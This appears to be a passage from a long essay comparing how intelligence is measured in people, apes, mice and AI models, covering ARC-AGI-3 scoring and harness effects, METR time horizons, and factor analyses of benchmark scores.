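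More recent models estimate speed and accuracy together, using data from computerized tests that record how long each answer takes. In the best-known one, which Wim van der Linden published in 2007, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. The logarithm of the time taken depends on the difference between how time-consuming the question is and how fast the person works. If a question typically takes 60 seconds, someone who works twice as fast as average should take about 30. The model also estimates how closely ability and speed are related across test-takers.

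The correlation between ability and speed varies from test to test, whereas it would be close to 1 if they were the same thing. It is sometimes negative, meaning that more able people tend to work more slowly, possibly because they are better at using all the time available. People can also choose to work faster and accept more mistakes. This trade-off differs between people and tasks, and some people do better under time pressure.

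People who answer quickly don't always answer accurately. This supports the view that speed is separate from the quality of thinking, but only for modest differences in speed. Everyone in these studies answers within minutes, so we can't infer from the results whether a mind that needed 34 years for each answer would be equally intelligent.

### Toddlers and apes

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind". Testing this directly requires giving people and animals the same tasks, which must not depend on language or schooling.

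In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave a battery of tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. As Burkart and colleagues describe it, the battery had 16 tasks. Ten concerned the physical world, including remembering locations, comparing quantities and judging which tool would work. Six concerned the social world, including learning a solution from someone else, following a person's gaze and working out what they intended.

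The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, and both did better than the orangutans. On the social tasks, the children responded correctly about twice as often as either kind of ape. If humans had more general intelligence from the start, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task. The result fits better with the idea that humans develop unusual skill at learning from other people very early, and that this skill later gives them access to their society's knowledge.

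The social tasks may have been harder for the apes, because they had to interpret the behaviour of humans, whereas the children responded to members of their own species. The children were also toddlers, who had yet to learn most of what distinguishes people from apes, so the comparison is stronger evidence about the species' starting abilities than about how far they can develop.

In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in the same data for either the chimpanzees or the children. The chimpanzees' scores suggested two factors and the children's three. Later, William Hopkins and colleagues gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found a general factor. They estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 53 per cent of the variation in it, and it remained stable when 86 of the chimpanzees took the tests again two years later. Burkart and colleagues attribute such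 disagreements partly to statistical choices, such as whether researchers sort the tasks into domains beforehand. The 2010 analysis is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack general intelligence, because nobody concludes from the same analysis that human children lack it.

### Different in kind, or greater capacity?

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind, even though humans evolved from other animals. They thought many animals can respond to similarities they perceive, but only humans can reason about relations that do not depend on appearances. For example, a person can understand that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, although the dog looks nothing like the bird. They believed this ability explains much of what is special about human language, causal reasoning and understanding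 of other minds.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that apparent counterexamples have simpler explanations. For example, a baboon that learns to match one display of identical shapes with another might be matching how uniform the displays look, rather than understanding sameness, because identical shapes look more uniform than mixed ones. In support of this, baboons do worse when the displays contain only a few shapes, even though the shapes are just as identical.

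In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans need no special mechanism of this sort. They propose that genetic changes increased how much information human brains can store and pass between systems such as memory and attention in a given time. They expect other animals to have some success at every ability supposed to be uniquely human, but to do worse than people even on simple tests of learning and memory.

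There is evidence for both expectations. Crows can match pairs of objects by whether the members of each pair are the same or different, and chimpanzees can solve problems about relations between relations after learning symbols for "same" and "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi collected results on simpler tasks, including the following.

| Task | Humans | Other animals |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out of three objects: trials needed to reach 90 per cent correct | 96 at age six, 203 at ages three to five | 2,208 for chimpanzees, 3,508 for monkeys |
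| Telling sequences apart: trials needed to reach 90 per cent correct | 30 | 400 for macaques |
| Repeating a series of locations: longest series with results reliably above chance | 6 | 3 or 4 for baboons |
| Finding pairs of face-down cards: number of cards that players can keep track of | 12 | Fewer than 4 for chimpanzees and macaques |

Some of these gaps can also be interpreted the other way. A child who understands "odd one out" as a rule will learn the task quickly, so the chimpanzees may be slow because they lack the relational reasoning that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli described. Differences in simple memory are harder to explain that way. In a task that required only recognising items from a list, pigeons' memories faded about three times as fast as monkeys', and monkeys' about three times as fast as humans'.

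Cantlon and Piantadosi also explain how a difference in capacity could produce abilities that seem entirely new. A learner who can hold four items in mind can see that AB occurs twice in the sequence ABAB, but one who can hold only three sees just AB or ABA and has no repetition to notice. In their computer model, short sequences had no rule shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. The model could detect patterns only when it could use more than about four or five items.

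Children's development fits this account to some extent. Understanding that another person believes something false looks like a completely new ability when it appears, usually at around five. But in one study of children aged three to five, the number of relations a child could handle at once explained 80 per cent of the age-related variation in scores on tests of this understanding. The study measured that number with tasks that had nothing to do with other people's beliefs.

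In another study, researchers taught a child and a bonobo to use a symbol keyboard from the age of three months, then tested them for nine months from around the age of two. The child's average utterance grew from 1.9 meaningful units to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", so he understood word order. He had trouble with sentences such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which require keeping more things in mind.

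This is also some evidence that culture doesn't explain the whole gap. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) argues that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities, not from innate brainpower. But the bonobo fell behind even though its language environment was much like the child's. The comparison is suggestive at best, since it involves only one child and one bonobo, and it doesn't show how much a human could achieve without a community.

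Cantlon and Piantadosi conclude that differences in degree can produce differences in kind. They and the defenders of *Darwin's Mistake* therefore agree that people do things no other animal does, and disagree mainly about what had to change in the brain. Deutsch could accept either view as an account of how humans became universal explainers, since he thinks a small improvement can cause a sudden jump in what a system can do.

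However, the capacity theory gives no reason to think that humans made the last such jump. Most adults can't follow "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", although it is grammatical. Cantlon and Piantadosi infer that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for people to understand. Pencil and paper help with many of these, as Deutsch would point out, but a mind that could take in the whole pattern at once might notice things that people would not think to write down.

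Cantlon and Piantadosi also draw support from the theory of computation. If a computer's memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states could recognise. With a little more memory, it can recognise others. But this boundary depends on how memory grows with the input, and a brain's memory doesn't expand when a person hears a longer sentence, so unaided humans are on the same side of it as apes. The theorem shows that a small increase in memory can make a very large difference, but it can't show that this happened in human evolution.

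A better test would be to change an animal's or a child's information capacity and see whether the supposedly human abilities changed with it. Cantlon and Piantadosi call for such causal experiments, but acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly.

### Which kind of generality do animals have?

Other animals show a general factor, g, too, and mice provide some of the best evidence. Mice in these studies typically do five or more tasks, such as learning a maze, telling smells apart and avoiding a shock. Burkart and colleagues report that g usually explains between 30 and 40 per cent of the variation in their performance, much as it does in people. Mice with higher g are also better at working out what a new item means by ruling out the ones they know. Training their working memory raises their g.

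These results could be misleading if some mice were bolder or fitter than others. In one study, researchers gave 43 mice 21 more tests of exploration, fear, strength and movement. General activity, physical condition and direct measures of fear did not explain g. Mice that explored more tended to have higher g, but in other experiments, drugs that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their learning.

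Burkart and colleagues use a capital G for a general factor that describes differences between species rather than between individuals. In an analysis of 24 groups of primates on nine kinds of task, a single factor correctly predicted about 85 per cent of the rankings between them. In another, covering 62 primate species, one factor explained 65 per cent of the variation in behaviours such as tool use, innovation and deception. In both, species with larger brains tended to score higher.

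Burkart and colleagues conclude that the minds of humans and other vertebrates combine inherited specialised abilities with general ones. They add that general learning can produce skills that look inherited. A person who has solved thousands of equations solves them quickly and with little effort. Chimpanzees from tool-using groups automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other groups do not. So many of a mind's fast, specialised skills may come from a general ability to learn.

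In *Domains of generality*, a commentary published with the review in 2017, Buskell and Halina object that Burkart and colleagues use "general" in several senses that are not equivalent. Sometimes it means being able to develop or behave differently in different conditions. This ability is very common in nature, and even sea moss, a tiny colonial animal, has some of it. Elsewhere, "general" means having no separate modules, or depending on learning, or being able to reason from beliefs about the world.

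The chosen meaning of "intelligence" affects which explanations of it work. Burkart and colleagues think that general intelligence evolved largely because animals benefited from learning from one another. But octopuses, which rarely meet except to mate, solve problems and seem to use information about their surroundings flexibly. Buskell and Halina also cite studies of grackles and New Caledonian crows in which behavioural flexibility was not associated with innovation, problem-solving speed or brain size.

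If these features vary independently, an animal's intelligence could be highly general in one respect and much less so in another. Generality could still come in degrees, but this would count against putting all animals on a single scale.

### Differences between people and differences between species

Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait" and deny that a pattern of variation reveals how minds work. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, have similar doubts about g, G and ranking species by cognitive ability.

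A general factor, g, can appear only if individuals differ. If every member of a species had exactly the same powerful general ability, their scores would vary only through luck and practice, and factor analysis might find no g even though the ability existed.

Two abilities can also be negatively correlated within each species but positively correlated across species. Suppose three animals of one species score 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1 on tests of memory and social skill, and three animals of another species score 11 and 13, 12 and 12, and 13 and 11. Within each species, the animals with better memories have worse social skills. But the second species averages 12 on both tests and the first only 2, so comparing the species would suggest that memory and social skill rise together. Burkart and colleagues say that when studies find G across species but no g within them, the most likely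 reason is that they tested too few animals, but this example shows that this need not be the reason.

Even if g explained all the differences between people, it would not explain what separates people from chimpanzees. Cantlon and Piantadosi explicitly make no claims about differences between people, because these may not have the same causes as differences between species. Similarly, some laptops are faster than others because they have newer chips or better cooling. But all laptops differ from an adding machine in that they can run any program, and a researcher who compared only laptops would never find this out, because they all share this ability.

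Studies of people can show whether training one ability improves others, or whether an injury can destroy one and spare the rest. These results are evidence about whether human intelligence is one ability or many. They can't show whether there is a boundary between humans and other animals, because everyone studied is human.

Comparisons between humans and other species are limited because only one living species has language, schools and rockets. Any other uniquely human feature, from the number of neurons in the cortex to the way people teach children, could explain the gap equally well. The gap may also look wider than it was, because species that might have filled part of it, such as *Homo erectus*, are extinct and can't be tested on Herrmann's 16 tasks.

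## AI tests in which time, cost and tools are varied

Testers can run one trained AI model several times and change only how long it reasons, which tools it has or how much it remembers between steps. They can't temporarily double a chimpanzee's memory to make a similar comparison. If a model's ability to do a task didn't depend on these resources, the result should be the same in every run.

### Puzzles with a price beside the score

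ARC-AGI is a series of tests that grew out of François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with red, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an average puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

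Brute force works on some of these puzzles too. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of operations that programmers had already written. A bigger computer could have searched further, so a higher score can come from more computing as well as from a better method. The foundation, ARC Prize, plots each score against the cost of the run, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls efficiency "a fundamental aspect in the measurement of intelligence". Its competitions set the budget in advance, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the limit as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The best team in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the second version's puzzles.

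Extra reasoning typically brings smaller and smaller gains, according to ARC Prize. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports an Anthropic model's scores at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before answering. The model scored 97.5 per cent at both settings on the first version of ARC Prize's test, while the higher setting raised its score on the second version from 88.3 to 90.4 per cent.

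### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares and presses a key or selects a square. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a is the system's number of actions on a level and h is the human baseline, the level score is

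(h ÷ a)², with h ÷ a capped at 1.15

To set the baseline, ARC Prize ranks everyone who completed the level by number of actions and takes the person in the middle, or the slower of the middle two. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and an unfinished level scores zero. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. The score for the whole game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. (The accompanying text gives the maximum for a level as 115 per cent, but the printed formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132.)

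Squaring the ratio can change who wins. Suppose Kim completes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions, while Omar matches the baseline but completes only the first three. With squaring, Omar wins by 40 per cent to 25. Without it, Kim would win by 50 to 40, and if only completion counted, by 100 to 40. The formula therefore includes a judgement about how much extra actions should matter.

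Some judgement of this kind is unavoidable, because a player with unlimited moves needs hardly any skill to win. *ARC-AGI-3* calculates that random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts, so a random player with 1,000 attempts would have about a 94 per cent chance of winning it. For later levels, ARC Prize aimed to keep the chance below 1 in 10,000 per attempt, but random play could still win with enough attempts. In official runs, ARC Prize stops any system that uses five times as many actions as humans did on a level. A score of zero on the leaderboard therefore means that the system failed within that limit.

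However, the score does not account for thinking time. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game reduce the score, so a system could reason for a week before each move without lowering it. The number of actions is therefore a poor measure of time and computation, although *ARC-AGI-3* presents it as a stand-in for both, as well as for data and risk. This is a good reason to keep reporting the cost beside the score.

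The claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games is true of people as a group, but a typical individual can't solve them all. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test if at least two of them completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

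### One model, two results

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two very different results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from runs with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and determines what the model can still see of its earlier work.

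ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score and total cost at six effort settings. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's features, which keep the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarise the conversation when it gets long.

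| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference to scores in the Standard harness, though Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the Provider Adapter harness, effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning in that harness beat Astra with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. The runs at maximum effort were the cheapest in both harnesses, probably because a model that works out the rules sooner makes fewer moves.

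An earlier experiment by OpenAI helps explain the gap. In July, the company found that ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the private reasoning of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own later runs with Astra were consistent with it.

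Astra's two results measure its play under different conditions, so neither is its one true score. It scored 62.7 per cent when it had to rely on its own notes to keep track of its plans, and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter, when it could remember them as the human testers could. The Provider Adapter result is therefore the more natural one to compare with people's results. The extra support contained no strategies for the games, so Astra still had to work out the rules itself.

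The Standard harness is useful for comparing different companies' models because it gives them all the same set-up, which is how ARC Prize defended it to The Decoder. But that set-up can be a bigger handicap for a model whose developers trained it to rely on retained reasoning. Comparing scores from different set-ups is worse. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent on the hidden games with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

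ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they solved. But Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter harness, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 per cent of levels. ARC Prize now describes a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that has grasped how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person. This sharp division applies to each game separately, and the number of games a model understands is still a matter of degree, so the pattern gives only limited support to the categorical view.

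ARC Prize also let Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no scratch pad and no way to run code. Still, Astra wrote the programs itself, so the case is closer to Einstein using his pencil than to someone asking a machine for the answer.

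Model rankings also depend on the budget. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) compares the leading models of late November. On one widely used index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting, but the top models are tied one setting lower. OpenAI's graphs show its own models reaching most scores at a much lower price, though Mowshowitz warns that the company chose which graphs to publish. The two imaginary systems changed places in the same way when the budget went from $1 to $100.

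### Energy and experience

Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before small bonuses, so the model cost roughly 27 times as much. Most of a tester's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, so ARC Prize also estimated the cost of the energy a tester's brain uses. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 30 watt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, with nine games in a session, that is about 0.067 cents a game.

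Dividing $342 by 0.067 cents suggests that the brain is about 500,000 times as efficient, but the comparison is unfair because the price of using Astra also covers chips, buildings and profit. If only 1 per cent of that price paid for electricity at the same rate, Astra would have used about 17 kilowatt-hours a game, some 5,000 times as much as a brain. The true share could be higher or lower, but the brain would use less energy unless the share were below about 1/500,000. These figures also leave out the energy used to train the model and raise the person.

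Either Astra or people can appear to need less experience, depending on when the count starts. In the games, Astra at maximum effort needed on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline. But before its first game, it had already been trained on far more data than any person could read. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, while someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion in 70 years. People also have experience that these figures omit, such as years of watching objects move and collide.

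Some of a model's earlier experience may also be unusually close to the test. When ARC Prize ran Google's Gemini 3 on the older puzzles, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, although the instructions never mentioned colours. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the training data. Partly for this reason, it designed the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the public ones. Even so, the score counts only the actions a player takes in the game, so it measures how quickly a system learns with everything it already has. It doesn't measure how much experience the system would need if it started from scratch.

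### Tasks measured in human time

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50 per cent time horizon. This measures a model's ability by the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time the task takes a person.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the method as it stood after METR expanded its set to 228 tasks, mostly in software. METR pays engineers to attempt each task, usually about four times, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 per cent of the tasks, too few attempts succeeded or the times were otherwise unusable, so an expert supplied a figure instead. The model then attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

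ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and α and β are numbers chosen to fit the model's results. The quantity p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of success, so under this equation each doubling of t divides the odds by the same amount. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

A five-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes humans. METR's calculation doesn't include how long the model takes.

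A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If METR's curve is right, each doubling of task length divided the model's odds of success by about 1.5, and its horizon would be about two minutes at 95 per cent and nearly 52 hours at 20 per cent. An engineer who can check the work and discard failures might reasonably use the 20 per cent horizon, but one who can't check it might need the 95 per cent horizon.

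The required success rate also affects how much progress we see. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong post, gives METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, released a few months before Opus 4.5, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Opus 4.5 could handle tasks more than twice as long as GPT-5 could at 50 per cent, but the two were almost equal at 80 per cent.

In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned against relying on measurements above 16 hours made with the tasks it then had. When a model succeeds at almost every task in the set, the results can't show where its success would begin to fall. The lengths of the hardest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95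 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that she didn't take the 12 hours literally.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports the findings second-hand, from The Information. By that account, recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal adds that the models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

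### Hours as a measure of difficulty

Human time is only a proxy for difficulty. A computer can instantly copy out 10,000 names, which would take a person hours, but for decades computers couldn't recognise a friend in a photograph, which people do in less than a second. Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that METR made a basic mistake by measuring difficulty by human time. METR does check whether the proxy works. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task changed the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28.

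Even on METR's own tasks, human time is a better proxy for difficulty at some lengths than at others. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and their curve predicted held-out results better than the standard one did. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI systems than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80 per cent horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both fall in this flat stretch, so a slight change in reliability could change them a lot.

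METR's tasks also differ from most paid work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves dealing with other people or AI agents, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or punish a single mistake. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work inside those companies, and that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon on such work grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would suggest. Real work often has unclear aims and a long, unrecorded history, so a week of it may be harder than a week-long test. If so, METR's horizons would poorly predict which jobs AI can do, but they could still fairly measure ability on well-defined software tasks.

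### From a rising curve to "in principle"

These curves are weak evidence that a model could do anything with enough computation. Suppose a system solves 40 of 100 tasks on a budget of $1 each, 60 on $10 and 75 on $100. The other 25 might need $1,000 each, or the system might never solve them on any budget. The curve up to $100 would be the same in either case. METR's trend over the years is even weaker evidence, because each dot on its graph is a different model, so the trend shows how fast developers have improved their models rather than what any one model would do with more time.

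A failure is just as hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent on a version of one ARC-AGI-3 game without a special harness, and 97.1 per cent with one that Duke University researchers had built. On another game, it scored 0.0 per cent both with and without the harness. Someone who saw only the first zero might have concluded that the model couldn't play that game, and it may have failed the other game only because nobody has yet found the right support.

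## Whether AI ability across tasks is one quantity, and where AGI begins

A model's performance in one game doesn't show what else it can do. To find out whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, researchers have applied the method that grew out of Spearman's work on schoolchildren, with AI models in place of the pupils. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) calls the analogy mathematical rather than cognitive, because the method analyzes patterns in a table of scores regardless of what produced them.

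### From many scores to a few factors

The table has a row for each model and a column for each test. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread, which keeps tests with widely spread scores from counting for more. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Factor analysis is similar but tries to separate out the variation specific to each test.

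If every pair of K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variation:

(1 + (K − 1)r) ÷ K

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the first principal component explains 60 per cent of the variance in their standardised scores. With the same correlation, it explains 75 per cent for two tests and 52.5 per cent for 20. Even for two unrelated tests, it would explain 50 per cent. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tests are therefore not directly comparable.

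The early studies seem to disagree. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 27 tasks, interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting how a text continues), and concluded that the models' capabilities "are not monolithic". *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) found one strong general factor among models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) also found one dominant component, plus two small ones that it labelled reasoning and programming.

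More recent work has mostly found a strong first factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has the largest sample of these newer studies. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five tests in the main analysis. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variation, though two more are larger than random data would produce.

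| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by one component, about 97% by three |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

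The results of the three-factor study are closer to the others than they first appear. Its 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the formula above the first component accounts for at least 58 per cent of the variance. The three factors also correlated with one another, at between 0.22 and 0.51. Such data can be described as one general ability with some variations or as three overlapping abilities, and the choice is partly the analyst's. The study had nearly as many tasks as AI models, and its three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, although a second statistical method grouped the tasks in much the same way.

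### One number or eighteen

The research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that every model has one level of ability and every test has one level of difficulty. A model's expected score on a test rises along an S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the test's difficulty, and the steepness of the curve varies by test. Epoch AI chooses the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores.

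This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If an old model took only easy tests and a new one only hard tests, models that took some of both can link them. The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 150, so a 20-point gap does not mean one model is a particular percentage more capable than the other.

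The index is useful for following progress, but it can't show that ability is one quantity, because that is an assumption of the method. If a model is excellent at mathematics but poor at interpreting images, its score will depend on how many tests of each kind it took.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They rate test questions on 18 scales for their demands on such things as attention, reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and they applied these scales to 63 tasks and 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, so each model gets a profile of scores instead of a single total.

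These ratings come from the questions themselves, so adding or removing models does not change them, whereas factors do change because they describe differences between the models in the sample. A profile doesn't show whether the 18 scales match 18 abilities inside the model, since people wrote the scales, but it can help explain why a model fails. If a question requires little knowledge and a lot of reasoning, and the model usually succeeds at that level of knowledge but not at that level of reasoning, weak reasoning is the likely cause of the failure.

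### Why the first factor is so strong

Language models differ enormously in size, and larger ones tend to do better at nearly everything. Suppose size accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in scores on each of five tests, and the remaining variation in each test is unrelated to that in the others. Every pair of tests then correlates at 0.8, and the first principal component accounts for 84 per cent of the total variation. Yet among models of the same size, a good score on one test would not help predict scores on the others.

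There is good evidence that size matters in this way. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is often mostly a proxy for the language model's size. In Kearns's statistical model, size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence test scores. This statistical model has no dominant factor, yet it fitted the scores better than ordinary factor analysis did. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar tests better than a method based on size and principal components.

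The general factor may still be real. A larger model might do better because it has more of one ability that every test uses, or because many separate abilities each improved. Either would produce the same correlation between size and scores, and statistically removing the effect of size may also remove a real general ability.

Time has a similar effect, because newer models are usually better at everything. Krakauer found that release dates accounted for between 47 and 72 per cent of the variation in each test. After he subtracted this trend, the first component still accounted for 77 per cent of the remaining variation, so steady progress is not the whole explanation. But developers release large and small models in the same month, so removing the effect of time doesn't remove the effect of size.

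Common training data could also raise the correlations. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text from the internet, and a company that gathers more and better text will improve its model's performance in law, history and mathematics together. The company may also pay experts to write training material for each subject. Scores in all the subjects could then rise together even if learning history did nothing for a model's mathematics. Learning one subject may also improve a model's performance in another, and we can't separate the two effects from a table of final scores.

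The choice of tests also affects the result. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, and their three tests of specialist knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so these were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac also point out that many of the tests were very long, which reduces the influence of chance and allows higher correlations. For these reasons, the 66 per cent they found does not show that models are more unified than people, for whom the figure is usually 40 to 50 per cent. They call their factor "artificial general ability" because they aren't sure whether it reflects intelligence or only what the models have learned.

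### Is the general factor weakening?

Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked in early 2024 and then declined as developers began to specialise. On four tests, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80 per cent among seven models from the following six months and 64 per cent among four later ones.

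The last figure is very weak evidence because, as Krakauer acknowledges, four models are too few for a test of statistical significance. The decline may also have occurred because several of these tests were becoming too easy by late 2024. When most models get nearly full marks on a test, the remaining differences are largely due to chance, and chance differences on separate tests don't correlate. Harder tests might have shown that the same models still differed in general ability.

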